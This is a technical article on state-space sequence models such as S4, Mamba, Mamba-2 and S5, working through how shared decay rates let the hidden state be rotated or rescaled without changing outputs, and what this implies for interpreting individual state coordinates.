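# Shared decay rates in state-space models and the freedom to rotate the hidden state

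## State-space models, decay rates and privileged bases

A state-space model is a type of neural network layer that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, its hidden state, from each element to the next. In language modelling, the elements are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As the layer updates its state with each new token, the older contents fade at a speed called the decay rate. The main alternative is the attention layer of the transformer, which keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text.

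Researchers can start to study what a state-space model's hidden state holds by asking what each number in it represents. Whether this makes sense depends partly on the decay rates. When several numbers decay at the same rate, one can mix them together and adjust the neighbouring weights to match, which changes the model's coordinates but leaves its outputs exactly the same.

### The recurrence

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the paper that introduced the Mamba-2 architecture, write one step of the model as two equations. The first updates the hidden state:

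h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

The second turns the updated state into an output:

y_t = C_t^T h_t

Here x_t is the input at step t (a single number), h_t is the hidden state (a vector of N numbers) and y_t is the output. The N by N transition matrix A_t determines how the previous state contributes to the new one. The write vector B_t determines how much of the input is added to each coordinate of the state, and the read vector C_t gives the weights for summing the coordinates into the output. Each token enters a full layer as a long vector, and the layer runs a separate recurrence in parallel for each component, or channel, of that vector.

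If A_t is diagonal, each coordinate shrinks by its own decay factor and never touches the others. Take two coordinates with decay factors 0.9 and 0.5, a write vector B = (1, 1), a read vector C = (1, −1) and a state that starts at zero. The inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 then give:

| Step | Input | Slow coordinate (0.9) | Fast coordinate (0.5) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
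| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.729 | 1.125 | 0.604 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.556 | 0.563 | 0.994 |

An input's effect on the slow coordinate halves in between six and seven steps, while its effect on the fast one halves in a single step. After ten steps, about 35% of the input remains in the slow coordinate and less than a thousandth in the fast one, so the first can reasonably be called a long memory and the second a short one. An input from k steps back contributes 0.9^k − 0.5^k times its size to the output. With N coordinates, decay factors a_n and fixed B and C, this multiplier is the sum over n of C_n a_n^k B_n.

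### From a continuous rate to a decay factor

Most state-space models derive the decay factor from a continuous-time equation, h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), rather than learning it directly. The equation comes from the older theory of dynamical systems. For a single coordinate with rate a and no input, the solution is h(t) = exp(ta) h(0), which decays exponentially when a is negative. To apply this to tokens, the model assigns each token a duration, the step size Δ. Over that duration the coordinate is multiplied by exp(Δa). With a step size of 0.1, a rate of −1 gives a decay factor of 0.905 and a rate of −2 gives 0.819. With a step size of 1, the same rates give 0.368 and 0.135.

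The rate has to stay negative, or old inputs would grow without limit. In *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) recommend enforcing this, for instance by learning an unconstrained number and using minus its exponential as the rate. Their rates can also be complex, with the real part setting the decay and the imaginary part making the coordinate oscillate. In *Mamba*, the predecessor of Mamba-2, Gu and Dao (2023) use real rates by default.

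The input must also be converted, because it arrives over the whole duration of the token. The standard rule, zero-order hold, treats the input as constant over the step and multiplies the write vector's entry by (exp(Δa) − 1)/a. The Mamba paper gives this rule, but Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mamba-3* that the released code for Mamba and Mamba-2 multiplies by Δ instead. With a = −1 and Δ = 0.1, the two versions give 0.095 and 0.1, so the difference is small when the step is short.

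The choice between the two rules hardly matters for shared decay. Under either rule, coordinates with the same rate and step size get the same decay factor and input scaling, while coordinates with different real rates get different decay factors at any shared positive step size. So if the coordinates share a step size, one can count how many share a decay (their multiplicity) from either the rates or the factors.

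### Why the transition matrix is diagonal

Multiplying the state by a full N by N matrix A takes N² multiplications at every step, while a diagonal A takes only N. The difference is larger when computing the effect of an input many steps later, because this requires high powers of A, and raising a diagonal matrix to a power only means raising each diagonal entry to that power. With a diagonal A, the system separates into N one-dimensional systems, and Gu and colleagues describe the computation as "nearly trivial".

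Requiring A to be diagonal loses very little generality. For any invertible matrix V, replacing the state h with V⁻¹h, A with V⁻¹AV, B with V⁻¹B and C with V^T C leaves the outputs the same for every input. If complex entries are allowed, some change of this kind makes almost any square matrix diagonal, so almost every state-space model has an equivalent model with a diagonal A.

This also means that the coordinates of the state are open to choice. The convention of keeping A diagonal narrows that choice, by an amount that depends on whether the decay factors differ.

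Two algebraically equivalent models can express the same function but may still train very differently. Gu and colleagues tried a diagonal initialization, S4D-Real, whose eigenvalues match those of the non-diagonal matrix in S4, the earlier model they were simplifying. It scored 5.45 percentage points below their diagonal baseline on small images fed in pixel by pixel, and 10.17 points below it on spoken-word recognition.

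### Time-invariant and selective models

In the earlier models, A, B, C and Δ are the same at every step. Engineers call such a system linear time-invariant. The influence of an input then depends only on how long ago it arrived, so one can compute all the outputs at once as a convolution, a sliding weighted sum over the past.

That is a poor fit for text, where some tokens need to be remembered for a long time and others are filler. Gu and Dao illustrate this with Selective Copying, a task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random positions among irrelevant ones. An ungated S4 model, which has fixed dynamics, reached 18.3% accuracy. The same architecture reached 97.0% when it was made selective, meaning that B, C and Δ became functions of the current input.

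A large step size Δ drives exp(Δa) towards zero, which erases the previous state and writes the current token strongly, while a small Δ leaves the state nearly intact and adds almost nothing from the current token. With one coordinate, a rate of −1 and the functions that Gu and Dao choose, zero-order hold gives the recurrence h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t. Here g_t is the gate of older recurrent networks, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input.

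Mamba keeps the decay rates in A constant and varies only the step size Δ, because A acts only through the product ΔA. Selectivity can therefore speed up or slow down the decay of all N coordinates in a channel together, but at every token, coordinates with equal rates still decay equally and those with faster rates still decay faster.

### Privileged bases

A basis is the set of axes used to write down a vector. Some spaces inside a neural network have a basis whose axes the network's operations treat differently from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a basis privileged.

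A privileged basis usually arises from an elementwise activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). What the network computes therefore depends on the coordinates in which ReLU operates. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes this as breaking the space's rotational symmetry, after which activations may cluster along the axes.

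Without the activation function, the axes are no longer privileged. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives a simple example, the two-layer linear network f(x) = W₂W₁x. If we rotate the hidden layer by an orthogonal matrix O (one that preserves lengths and angles) and have the second layer undo the rotation, the network computes W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x, so no test of the outputs can distinguish the two versions.

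A privileged basis makes it possible for single coordinates to be meaningful but does not guarantee it, since a network can pack more features into a space than the space has dimensions, and many coordinates then respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues hold that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense if its basis is privileged. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's multilayer perceptrons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to find interpretable directions. These neurons have a privileged basis because they come directly after an elementwise activation function.

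The opposite case is the residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Because layers read from it and write to it through linear maps, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, expected its coordinates to be arbitrary. They found that in trained models the coordinates were not arbitrary, and tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer. An architecture's symmetry is therefore a reason to expect a result, but the trained weights have to be measured to check it.

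### What shared decay does to the axes

The hidden state of a state-space model resembles the residual stream in that B writes to it linearly, C reads from it linearly, and the recurrence has no activation function between steps. Only the transition matrix could therefore single out particular axes.

When the decay factors are distinct, rotating the hidden state changes the transition matrix. Rotating the two-coordinate example above by 45 degrees turns the write vector into (0, 1.41), the read vector into (1.41, 0), and the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5 into a matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it. The outputs are still 0, 0.4, 0.56 and so on, but each coordinate now depends on both coordinates from the previous step, and neither has its own decay factor. A model that has to keep its transition matrix diagonal cannot take this form, so the original axes are special as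 the directions that decay independently.

Suppose instead that both decay factors are 0.9 and C = (1, 1), so that the output does not cancel. After an input of 1, the outputs are 2, 1.8, 1.62. The same rotation turns both B and C into (0, 1.41) and leaves the transition matrix at 0.9 times the identity. The rotated model is therefore still diagonal, with the same decay factors and outputs. The input is split equally between the two coordinates in the original model but sits entirely in the second coordinate in the rotated model. Saying that coordinate two of the rotated model stores the input while coordinate one is idle would only describe an arbitrary choice in how the weights were written down.

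The argument to be examined is that distinct decay rates give the axes of a diagonal model a meaning, because each axis has its own timescale. On this argument, coordinates that share a decay rate can't be told apart by timescale, and the hidden state can be rotated freely within that group. If nothing else in the model distinguishes those axes, there is no basis for reading one coordinate in the group as one memory.

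That condition matters because the argument concerns only what the recurrence permits. A complete layer also contains operations before and after the recurrence, and some of these may act on each coordinate separately, which would fix the axes again. Training could also favour certain axes even where the layer's design does not.

### Where models share a decay factor

Mamba-2 imposes shared decay by design, so it does not depend on learned rates happening to coincide. Dao and Gu restrict the transition matrix from diagonal to a scalar times the identity, so one number multiplies the whole state. This slightly reduces expressive power but makes training much faster on hardware built for matrix multiplication.

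Gated DeltaNet, a related layer from the linear-attention family, likewise has one input-dependent decay factor for each head (a group of channels that work as a unit). It also applies a correction that depends on the current token and erases part of the state, so its full transition is more than a scalar. Lahoti and colleagues list both layers among those recently built into large hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with attention, and cite systems from NVIDIA, Tencent's Hunyuan team and the Kimi team. Kimi's layer, however, decays the state with a diagonal matrix that has a separate value for each dimension rather than one per head, as Dborin (2026) explains in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*.

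Gated DeltaNet remained in use through 2026. A post on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), describes a model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in August, with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for each token. The model combines Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention and previews the Qwen4 architecture. Alibaba released open weights for a Qwen4 model in December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Given the preview, that model probably includes Gated DeltaNet layers too. It is less clear whether the largest hybrids will keep using Mamba-2, because NVIDIA announced on 1 December 2026 that its Nemotron 4 models, due in early 2027, will have a new architecture, which it did not specify.

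## Which changes of basis leave a diagonal recurrence unchanged

Take a state-space model with transition matrix A, write vector B and read vector C, and record its hidden state in new coordinates g_t = T h_t, where T is any invertible N by N matrix. Multiplying the update equation by T, and inserting T⁻¹T (the identity) in front of the old state, gives

g_t = (T A T⁻¹) g_(t-1) + (T B) x_t

The output equation becomes y_t = C^T T⁻¹ g_t. As a column vector, the new read vector is therefore T^-T C, where T^-T is the transpose of T⁻¹. The full rule is

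(A, B, C) → (T A T⁻¹, T B, T^-T C)

This is the similarity transform, the same rule as in the previous section with T in place of V⁻¹. Control engineers used it long before state-space language models existed, and textbooks such as *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) derive it. The paper that introduced S4, *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), proves it as a lemma and adds that the transform commutes with discretization. For the exponential rule, exp(Δ T A T⁻¹) equals T exp(ΔA) T⁻¹, so changing the basis before or after converting rates into decay factors gives the same result.

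The argument also works when A, B and C vary from token to token. Dao and Gu unroll the recurrence to show that the input at step s contributes C_t^T A_t … A_(s+1) B_s x_s to the output at step t. After the substitution, every T⁻¹ in this product is next to a T and cancels. Rochau (2026) proves a general version in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, where the matrices may depend on any earlier input and the starting state may be nonzero, as long as T also multiplies it. T must still be the same at every token.

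### Maps that commute with the transition

The similarity transform always preserves the outputs, but it usually changes A. A layer that stores only a diagonal A cannot represent a full matrix T A T⁻¹. We therefore look for maps T that leave A unchanged, so that T A T⁻¹ = A, or equivalently T A = A T. The matrices that satisfy T A = A T form the commutant of A.

For a diagonal A with entries a_1 to a_N, one can check the equation entry by entry. The entry in row i and column j is T_ij a_j on the left and a_i T_ij on the right, so the condition is

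T_ij (a_j − a_i) = 0

If coordinates i and j have the same decay factor, T_ij can be any number. If their decay factors differ, T_ij must be zero.

If the coordinates are ordered so that equal decay factors are adjacent, and the r distinct values have multiplicities m_1 to m_r, then T consists of r square blocks along the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. The blocks have sizes m_1 to m_r, and each can be any invertible matrix of its size. These matrices T form the group GL(m_1) × … × GL(m_r), where GL(m) is the group of invertible m by m matrices. If T must also preserve the length of every state vector, each block has to be orthogonal, and the group shrinks to O(m_1) × … × O(m_r). Orthogonal matrices include reflections as well as rotations, but reflections add no continuous parameters.

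An unrestricted block of size m has m² free entries, so the commutant has dimension m_1² + … + m_r², the count that *Multiple eigenvalues* (2007) gives. An orthogonal block has m(m − 1)/2 free parameters, one for each pair of axes. For a state with 128 coordinates, the totals are:

| Decay factors | Parameters of the invertible maps | Parameters of the rotations |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 distinct | 128 | 0 |
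| 64 pairs | 256 | 64 |
| 16 groups of 8 | 1,024 | 448 |
| 2 groups of 64 | 8,192 | 4,032 |
| 127 equal, 1 different | 16,130 | 8,001 |
| All 128 equal | 16,384 | 8,128 |

The 128 parameters in the first row are rescalings. Multiplying a coordinate's entry in B by ten and dividing its entry in C by ten leaves the output unchanged. Distinct decay factors therefore fix the axes but not the scale along each axis. If one coordinate of a trained model holds much larger numbers than another, the recurrence alone gives no reason to think it stores more information. The zero in the same row means that no continuous rotation remains, although one can still flip the sign of any coordinate.

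The last two rows differ by only 254 of 16,384 parameters, because giving one coordinate its own decay factor leaves the freedom among the other 127 unchanged. *Statistics of centralizers of integer matrices* (2026) proves that the commutant, or centralizer, of an n by n matrix has dimension between n and n². The dimension reaches n² only when the matrix is a scalar times the identity. For n of at least four, the next highest value is n² − 2n + 2, which occurs when all but one of the coordinates share a decay factor.

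A weaker requirement is that T A T⁻¹ be diagonal but not necessarily equal to A. A similarity transform preserves eigenvalues, so the new diagonal contains the old entries in some order. T A T⁻¹ therefore equals P A P⁻¹ for some permutation matrix P, which means that P⁻¹T commutes with A. Every T that keeps A diagonal is thus a permutation matrix times an invertible matrix that commutes with A. If the decay factors are distinct, T has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column.

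Permutations matter when comparing two trained models, because coordinate 5 of the first may correspond to coordinate 12 of the second. But a permutation only relabels the axes, so a correct description of what coordinate 5 stores still applies to coordinate 12 after the relabelling. A rotation within a group of coordinates that share a decay rate, however, can spread the same content over every coordinate in the group.

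### An example with three coordinates

Let A = diag(0.9, 0.9, 0.5), B = (3, 4, 1) and C = (1, 1, −1). Rotate the first two coordinates by about 53 degrees, using the 2 by 2 block with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The write vector becomes (5, 0, 1) and the read vector becomes (1.4, −0.2, −1), while A stays exactly the same. After a single input of 1, the two models run as follows:

| Steps since the input | Original state | Rotated state | Output of both |
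|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4, 1) | (5, 0, 1) | 6 |
| 1 | (2.7, 3.6, 0.5) | (4.5, 0, 0.5) | 5.8 |
| 2 | (2.43, 3.24, 0.25) | (4.05, 0, 0.25) | 5.42 |

The original model spreads the slowly decaying content over two coordinates, and the rotated model keeps all of it in one.

Rotating the first and third coordinates by 45 degrees mixes coordinates with different decay factors, 0.9 and 0.5, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. The transition matrix becomes one with rows (0.7, 0, −0.2), (0, 0.9, 0) and (−0.2, 0, 0.7), where the sign of the 0.2 depends on the direction of the rotation. A layer that could apply this full matrix would still output 6, 5.8 and 5.42, but one that kept only the diagonal would output 5.0 instead of 5.8 at the second step.

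More generally, rotating two coordinates by an angle θ produces off-diagonal entries of size ½ |a_i − a_j| |sin 2θ|. These entries shrink smoothly as the two decay factors approach each other, even though the dimension count jumps only when the factors are exactly equal. With factors of 0.90 and 0.89, a 45-degree rotation gives off-diagonal entries of 0.005. Dropping them would make both coordinates decay by a factor of 0.895 at each step, and the resulting error in how much of an input either coordinate retains would never exceed about 2% of that input. Coordinates with nearly equal decay factors are therefore almost as interchangeable in practice as those with equal ones.

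### Why "rotation" understates the freedom

Suppose that all N coordinates share one decay factor a_t, which may change from token to token. The decay factors are then ordinary numbers and can move to the front of the unrolled product, as *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* shows. The input at step s contributes

(a_t … a_(s+1)) (C_t^T B_s) x_s

to the output at step t. The write and read vectors enter only through the inner product C_t^T B_s. Since (T^-T C_t)^T (T B_s) equals C_t^T B_s for every invertible T, nothing in this formula requires T to be a rotation.

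In the example above, let T be the shear that adds the second coordinate to the first. The first two entries of the write vector change from (3, 4) to (7, 4), and those of the read vector change from (1, 1) to (1, 0). Their inner product is still 7, but the length of this part of the write vector has grown from 5 to about 8.1, and the second coordinate now stores a 4 that does not affect the output. A rotation would have preserved both lengths and the angle between the two vectors.

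In a purely additive recurrence, where each token only shrinks the state and adds something to it, lengths and angles within the state are thus as arbitrary as the axes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about the query and key vectors of attention without position encoding, which correspond to C and B. The argument needs only the special case T = cI. An inner product between keys that was the same in all coordinates would have to equal c² times itself for every c, so it would be zero. Cosine similarity between two write vectors therefore depends on the chosen coordinates, while the inner product of a read vector with a write vector does not.

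The converse also holds under a mild rank condition. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that if two pairs of full-rank query and key matrices in an attention head have the same product, an invertible matrix relates the two query matrices and its inverse transpose relates the two key matrices. If full-rank linear maps produce B and C, the same algebra applies to those maps, and these invertible changes are the only ones that preserve their product.

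These maps are limited to rotations only if something depends on length. One candidate is a penalty on squared weights. Yao and colleagues note that such a penalty has this effect on linear probes, the simple classifiers fitted to a network's activations, and weight decay should act similarly on the matrices W_B and W_C that produce the write and read vectors. Changing these to T W_B and T^-T W_C keeps the outputs the same but generally changes the sum of squared weights. Among all equivalent full-rank pairs, that sum is smallest when W_B W_B^T = W_C W_C^T, and the pairs that reach the minimum differ only by an orthogonal matrix. The penalty affects which of several equivalent models training tends to produce, but the recurrence itself still allows the same changes of basis. The delta rule, the erasing correction in Gated DeltaNet, does restrict the recurrence, because Nazari and Rusch (2026)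 prove in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* that it keeps its form only under orthogonal maps.

Finite precision is another reason to prefer rotations, because many invertible changes of basis that are valid in exact arithmetic are useless on a computer. The S4 paper derives an explicit matrix that would diagonalize its standard transition matrix, with entries as large as 2^(4N/3). For N = 64 that is about 5 × 10²⁵, which is too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to give useful results. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so it does not amplify rounding errors.

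Other conditions can also remove the rotations. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) shrinks models during training using two classical matrices called Gramians. The first measures how strongly inputs can drive each direction of the state, and the second measures how strongly each direction affects the outputs. For a stable time-invariant system in which inputs reach every direction and outputs reveal every direction, some T makes the two Gramians equal and diagonal. Each diagonal entry then measures the importance of one new coordinate, and the method discards the least important coordinates. When the diagonal entries are all different, this choice fixes the axes up to sign.

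These axes come from a measure of importance that the engineer adds, and they need not be the axes along which the state decays independently. The transition matrix is generally no longer diagonal in the new coordinates, and Chahine and colleagues point out that some architectures require diagonalizing it again after the reduction.

### Repeated eigenvalues and oscillation

Two coordinates can have the same decay factor on the diagonal and still allow no rotation, if one feeds into the other. The simplest case is the Jordan block

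J = [a 1; 0 a]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its only eigenvalue is a, with multiplicity two, but no change of basis makes J diagonal. The matrices that commute with a Jordan block are the upper-triangular ones with equal entries along each diagonal, as *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Quadratic Isomorphism of Polynomials* (2013) recalls. For J, they have the form [p q; 0 p]. That leaves two parameters instead of the four that a diagonal matrix with a repeated entry would allow. For a block of size m, the number is m instead of m². An orthogonal matrix of this form must have q = 0 and p = ±1, so it can only leave the state alone or flip the sign of the whole block.

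The outputs also differ from those of a diagonal model. If an input enters the second coordinate and the output reads the first, the input's effect after k steps is k a^(k−1). With a = 0.9, this effect starts at zero, rises to about 3.87 after nine or ten steps, and then fades. A combination of exponentials that share a single decay factor cannot have this shape.

A diagonal layer cannot contain a Jordan block, so the group of block-shaped maps above applies to it without exception. However, Rochau shows that, over any fixed finite sequence, complex diagonal models can approximate the outputs of a model with a constant Jordan-type transition arbitrarily closely. For the block above, decay factors of 0.9 and 0.901 with read weights of −1,000 and +1,000 give 3.89 after ten steps instead of 3.87. This output comes entirely from the small difference between the two decay factors. The 2% bound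 for nearly equal factors applied to what each coordinate retains before the read vector multiplies it, and weights this large turn a negligible error into a serious one.

Some diagonal models have complex decay factors ρe^(iθ), where ρ sets how fast a coordinate shrinks and θ is the angle by which it turns at each step. Coordinates with the same ρ and different θ shrink equally fast but have different eigenvalues, so a change of basis T that satisfies T_ij (a_j − a_i) = 0 cannot mix them. In the S4D initialization, for example, all coordinates have the same real part but different imaginary parts.

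In real numbers, each complex coordinate is a pair of coordinates that the recurrence rotates by θ and shrinks by ρ. Yao and colleagues work out the commutant for the same arrangement of planes in rotary position embeddings, a technique that marks a token's position in attention by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates at set frequencies. When all the frequencies differ, the only allowed maps rotate and rescale each plane separately. When m frequencies coincide, any invertible m by m complex matrix can mix those planes. A common decay factor multiplies everything by the same number and so does not affect which matrices commute. For four real coordinates that all shrink by 0.9 at each step, this gives:

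| Oscillation | Parameters of the invertible maps | Parameters of the rotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 |
| Two planes with the same frequency | 8 | 4 |
| Two planes with different frequencies | 4 | 2 |

The state decays at the same rate in all three cases, so counting the freedom to change basis in a complex model requires comparing both the magnitudes and the phases of the eigenvalues.

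### Transitions that change from token to token

In a selective model, one fixed T has to satisfy T A_t = A_t T for every transition any input can produce. T can therefore mix two coordinates only if their decay factors are equal at every token. Consider four coordinates with decay factors (0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5) at one token and (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) at the next. Each transition has two pairs of equal factors, so the invertible maps that commute with it alone have eight free parameters, and the rotations have two angles. But no two coordinates have equal factors at both tokens, so the only invertible maps that commute with both transitions are those that rescale each of the four coordinates separately. Rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees would leave the first transition unchanged but give the second off-diagonal entries of size 0.25.

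The multiplicity in a selective model is therefore the number of coordinates whose decay factors are the same function of the input. In Mamba, each channel has constant real rates and a single step size, so factors that are equal at one token are equal at every token, and it is enough to check one. This is not enough when a gate computes a separate factor for each coordinate, because two factors can be equal at one token and differ at the next. It can also fail with complex rates. If two rates have the same real part and their frequencies differ by 2π/Δ, their decay factors are equal at step size Δ but generally not at others.

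According to Rochau, a family of transitions that are not diagonal as written becomes diagonal in some other fixed basis exactly when each transition is diagonalizable and every pair commutes. Mamba and gated linear attention meet this condition, but DeltaNet generally does not, because the corrections for two different tokens usually do not commute. When the condition holds, one can read the decay factors off the diagonal in the new basis and group them as before.

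This all assumes that T is fixed. If T_t can change at every token, the new transition is T_t A_t T_(t-1)⁻¹, and the constraint nearly disappears. Rochau shows that if the transitions are invertible, setting T_t to the inverse of A_t … A_1 turns every transition into the identity. Even the model with decay factors 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 then appears not to decay, and any invertible map can mix its three coordinates.

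The decay has moved into the write and read vectors. After 100 tokens, the write vector's third entry has to be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times larger than before the change of basis. In a selective model, the new write vector also depends on the decay factors of every earlier token, whereas a real layer computes B_t from the current token or a short window. A fixed T avoids this, since T B_t needs no more information than B_t does. If a plain linear map produces B_t, one can build T into the map's weights.

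When the decay factors are complex, a milder moving basis is useful in practice: T_t can undo the angle through which each plane has turned so far. The recurrence then only shrinks each plane, and the accumulated rotations move into B and C. Lahoti and colleagues use this in Mamba-3, where all the planes of a head also share one decay factor. The remaining recurrence multiplies the whole state by a single number, so on its own it allows every invertible map, including those that mix planes with different frequencies. But the layer still produces its write and read vectors by turning each plane through its own angle. A map that mixes planes with different angles generally needs vectors that this step can't produce with any fixed weights, so the layer allows fewer changes of basis than its recurrence does.

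## Equal decay rates in time-invariant models and at initialization

A diagonal recurrence allows rotation only among coordinates that share a decay factor. In a time-invariant model, where A, B, C and Δ stay fixed, such coordinates can do no more than a single coordinate could if the channel has one input and one output, which is a good reason to avoid repeated factors. Most standard initializations have no repeats within a channel. S5, a layer with many inputs and outputs, starts from repeated eigenvalues, but its step sizes separate them before training begins.

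### One input and one output

An input from k steps back contributes the sum of c_i a_i^k b_i to the output, where b_i and c_i are the entries of the write and read vectors. If m coordinates share the decay factor a, their part of that sum is

(c_1 b_1 + … + c_m b_m) a^k

A single coordinate with decay factor a and weight c_1 b_1 + … + c_m b_m gives the same response as m coordinates that share that factor. In the three-coordinate example of the previous section, the two coordinates with factor 0.9 had write entries 3 and 4 and read entries both equal to 1, so their combined weight is 7. A two-coordinate model with A = diag(0.9, 0.5), B = (7, 1) and C = (1, −1) therefore produces the same outputs of 6, 5.8 and 5.42.

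Within any tied group of m coordinates, some rotation points the write vector along the first axis, as the 53-degree rotation did when it turned (3, 4) into (5, 0). The other m − 1 coordinates then receive no input, so they stay at zero if they start there. A channel whose 64 coordinates all share one decay factor can therefore compute only what one coordinate can, and a channel with 16 tied groups of four can compute only what 16 coordinates can. If the products c_i b_i in a group sum to zero, the group contributes nothing to the output, even though its state keeps changing.

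Before any rotation, each tied coordinate holds b_i times the same running sum of past inputs. In the example, the two numbers are always in the ratio 3 to 4, so together they hold only one memory.

The same collapse happens with complex decay factors if the factors have the same magnitude and phase. It does not happen in selective models, because their write and read vectors change from token to token, so no fixed weight can replace the sum of products.

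### Several inputs and outputs

Suppose now that each step brings a vector of inputs and produces a vector of outputs. Each coordinate then has a vector b_i of write weights, one for each input, and a vector c_i of read weights, one for each output. The response of a tied group after k steps is a^k times the matrix

R = c_1 b_1^T + … + c_m b_m^T

Each term has rank one, so it passes on only one weighted sum of the inputs. The whole matrix can have rank up to m, but no higher than the number of inputs or outputs. The group needs a number of coordinates equal to the rank of R, and only the coordinates beyond that are unnecessary.

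A model might have two inputs, two outputs and two coordinates that both decay by a factor of 0.9 at each step. The first coordinate stores the first input and sends it to the first output, and the second does the same for the second input and output. R is then the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which has rank two. A single coordinate could not replace the pair, because it could store only one mixture of the two inputs.

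After a rotation by 45 degrees, one coordinate stores the sum of the two inputs and the other stores their difference, each divided by √2. The outputs do not change. The pair holds two memories, but the recurrence gives no reason to describe them as "first input and second input" rather than "sum and difference."

S4 and S5 differ in this respect. An S4 layer runs a separate recurrence for each of its H channels. In *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) replaced these with a single recurrence that takes all H inputs at once, and called the result S5. They prove that if all the S4 channels share a transition matrix and a step size, the state of the matching S5 layer is the sum of the H channel states. The S5 layer can therefore store N numbers instead of HN, because each of its outputs applies the same weights to every channel's state.

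A real S4 layer has a separate read vector for each channel. For any one shared decay factor, R is then a diagonal matrix with entries c_h b_h, one per channel. Its rank can be as high as H, so the H coordinates that share the factor do not collapse into fewer. Mixing coordinates from different channels would leave the transition unchanged, but it would put nonzero entries in B and C where S4 has no parameters. S5 has dense B and C matrices, so it could represent such a mixture within a tied group.

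### Starting rates in S4D and Mamba

Gu and Dao initialize Mamba's real rates with S4D-Real, which gives the N coordinates of each channel the rates −1, −2, …, −N. The code of lrnnx, an open-source library with its own version of Mamba, copies the list from 1 to N into every channel and draws one random initial step size per channel.

Each rate thus occurs exactly once in every channel. At a step size of 0.1 and N = 16, the decay factors in a channel range from 0.905 down to 0.202. Because the decay factors all differ, no rotation is available at the first training step. One can still rescale a coordinate or flip its sign, but the change has to be the same in every channel because all of Mamba's channels share B_t and C_t.

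For complex states, Gu and Dao default to S4D-Lin, with rates −1/2 + ni. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) gives the frequencies as πn instead, but the argument holds for either spacing. With frequencies πn and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies every coordinate's magnitude by 0.951 and rotates the first three coordinates by 0, 18 and 36 degrees. Because the angles differ, no allowed map mixes the coordinates, as the previous section explained.

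One can still rotate each coordinate by its own angle, so its real and imaginary parts have no separate meaning, although the coordinate as a whole does. The same is true of S4D-Inv, a variant that keeps the real part of −1/2 but spaces the frequencies differently.

*Uncovering the Spectral Bias* points out that the step size in S4D-Lin controls both the decay and the frequency, so the accidental ties between different complex rates mentioned earlier are possible. For example, at a step size of exactly 0.1, coordinates whose indices differ by 20 have equal decay factors. A step size drawn at random from a continuous range almost never equals such a value.

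### The repeated blocks in S5

S5 starts from a matrix called HiPPO-N, which comes from a theory of compressing a signal's history into a short list of polynomial coefficients. Its eigenvalues all have real part −1/2 but distinct imaginary parts, so no eigenvalue repeats. But Smith and colleagues found that many tasks benefit from starting instead with J identical, smaller HiPPO-N matrices placed along the diagonal, which makes each eigenvalue occur J times.

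The S5 layer for ListOps, a task of evaluating nested lists of arithmetic operations, is an extreme case. It has a state of size 16 and eight 2 by 2 blocks, each with eigenvalues −0.5 ± 0.866i. S5 stores one member of each conjugate pair, which leaves eight complex coordinates with exactly the same rate. If they also had the same step size, any invertible 8 by 8 complex matrix could mix them.

S5 has a separate step size Δ for each coordinate, and Smith and colleagues draw its logarithm at random, usually so that Δ falls between 0.001 and 0.1. Every eigenvalue has real part −1/2, so each decay factor has magnitude exp(−Δ/2). Two decay factors can therefore be equal only if their step sizes are equal. Independent draws from a continuous range practically never are, so the decay rates already differ before the first gradient update.

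The table gives the number of free parameters in the length-preserving maps for several of the S5 layers, first as if each layer had one step size and then with its actual, separate step sizes. A group of J tied complex coordinates has J² free parameters, so a layer with state size P has PJ/2 in total. Without ties it has P/2, one angle for each stored coordinate.

| Task | State size P | Blocks J | One shared step size | Separate step sizes |
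|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 16 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| Text (film reviews) | 192 | 12 | 1,152 | 96 |
| Image (small pictures, pixel by pixel) | 384 | 3 | 576 | 192 |
| Path-X (tracing a line in a large picture) | 256 | 16 | 2,048 | 128 |
| Sequential MNIST (handwritten digits) | 128 | 1 | 64 | 64 |

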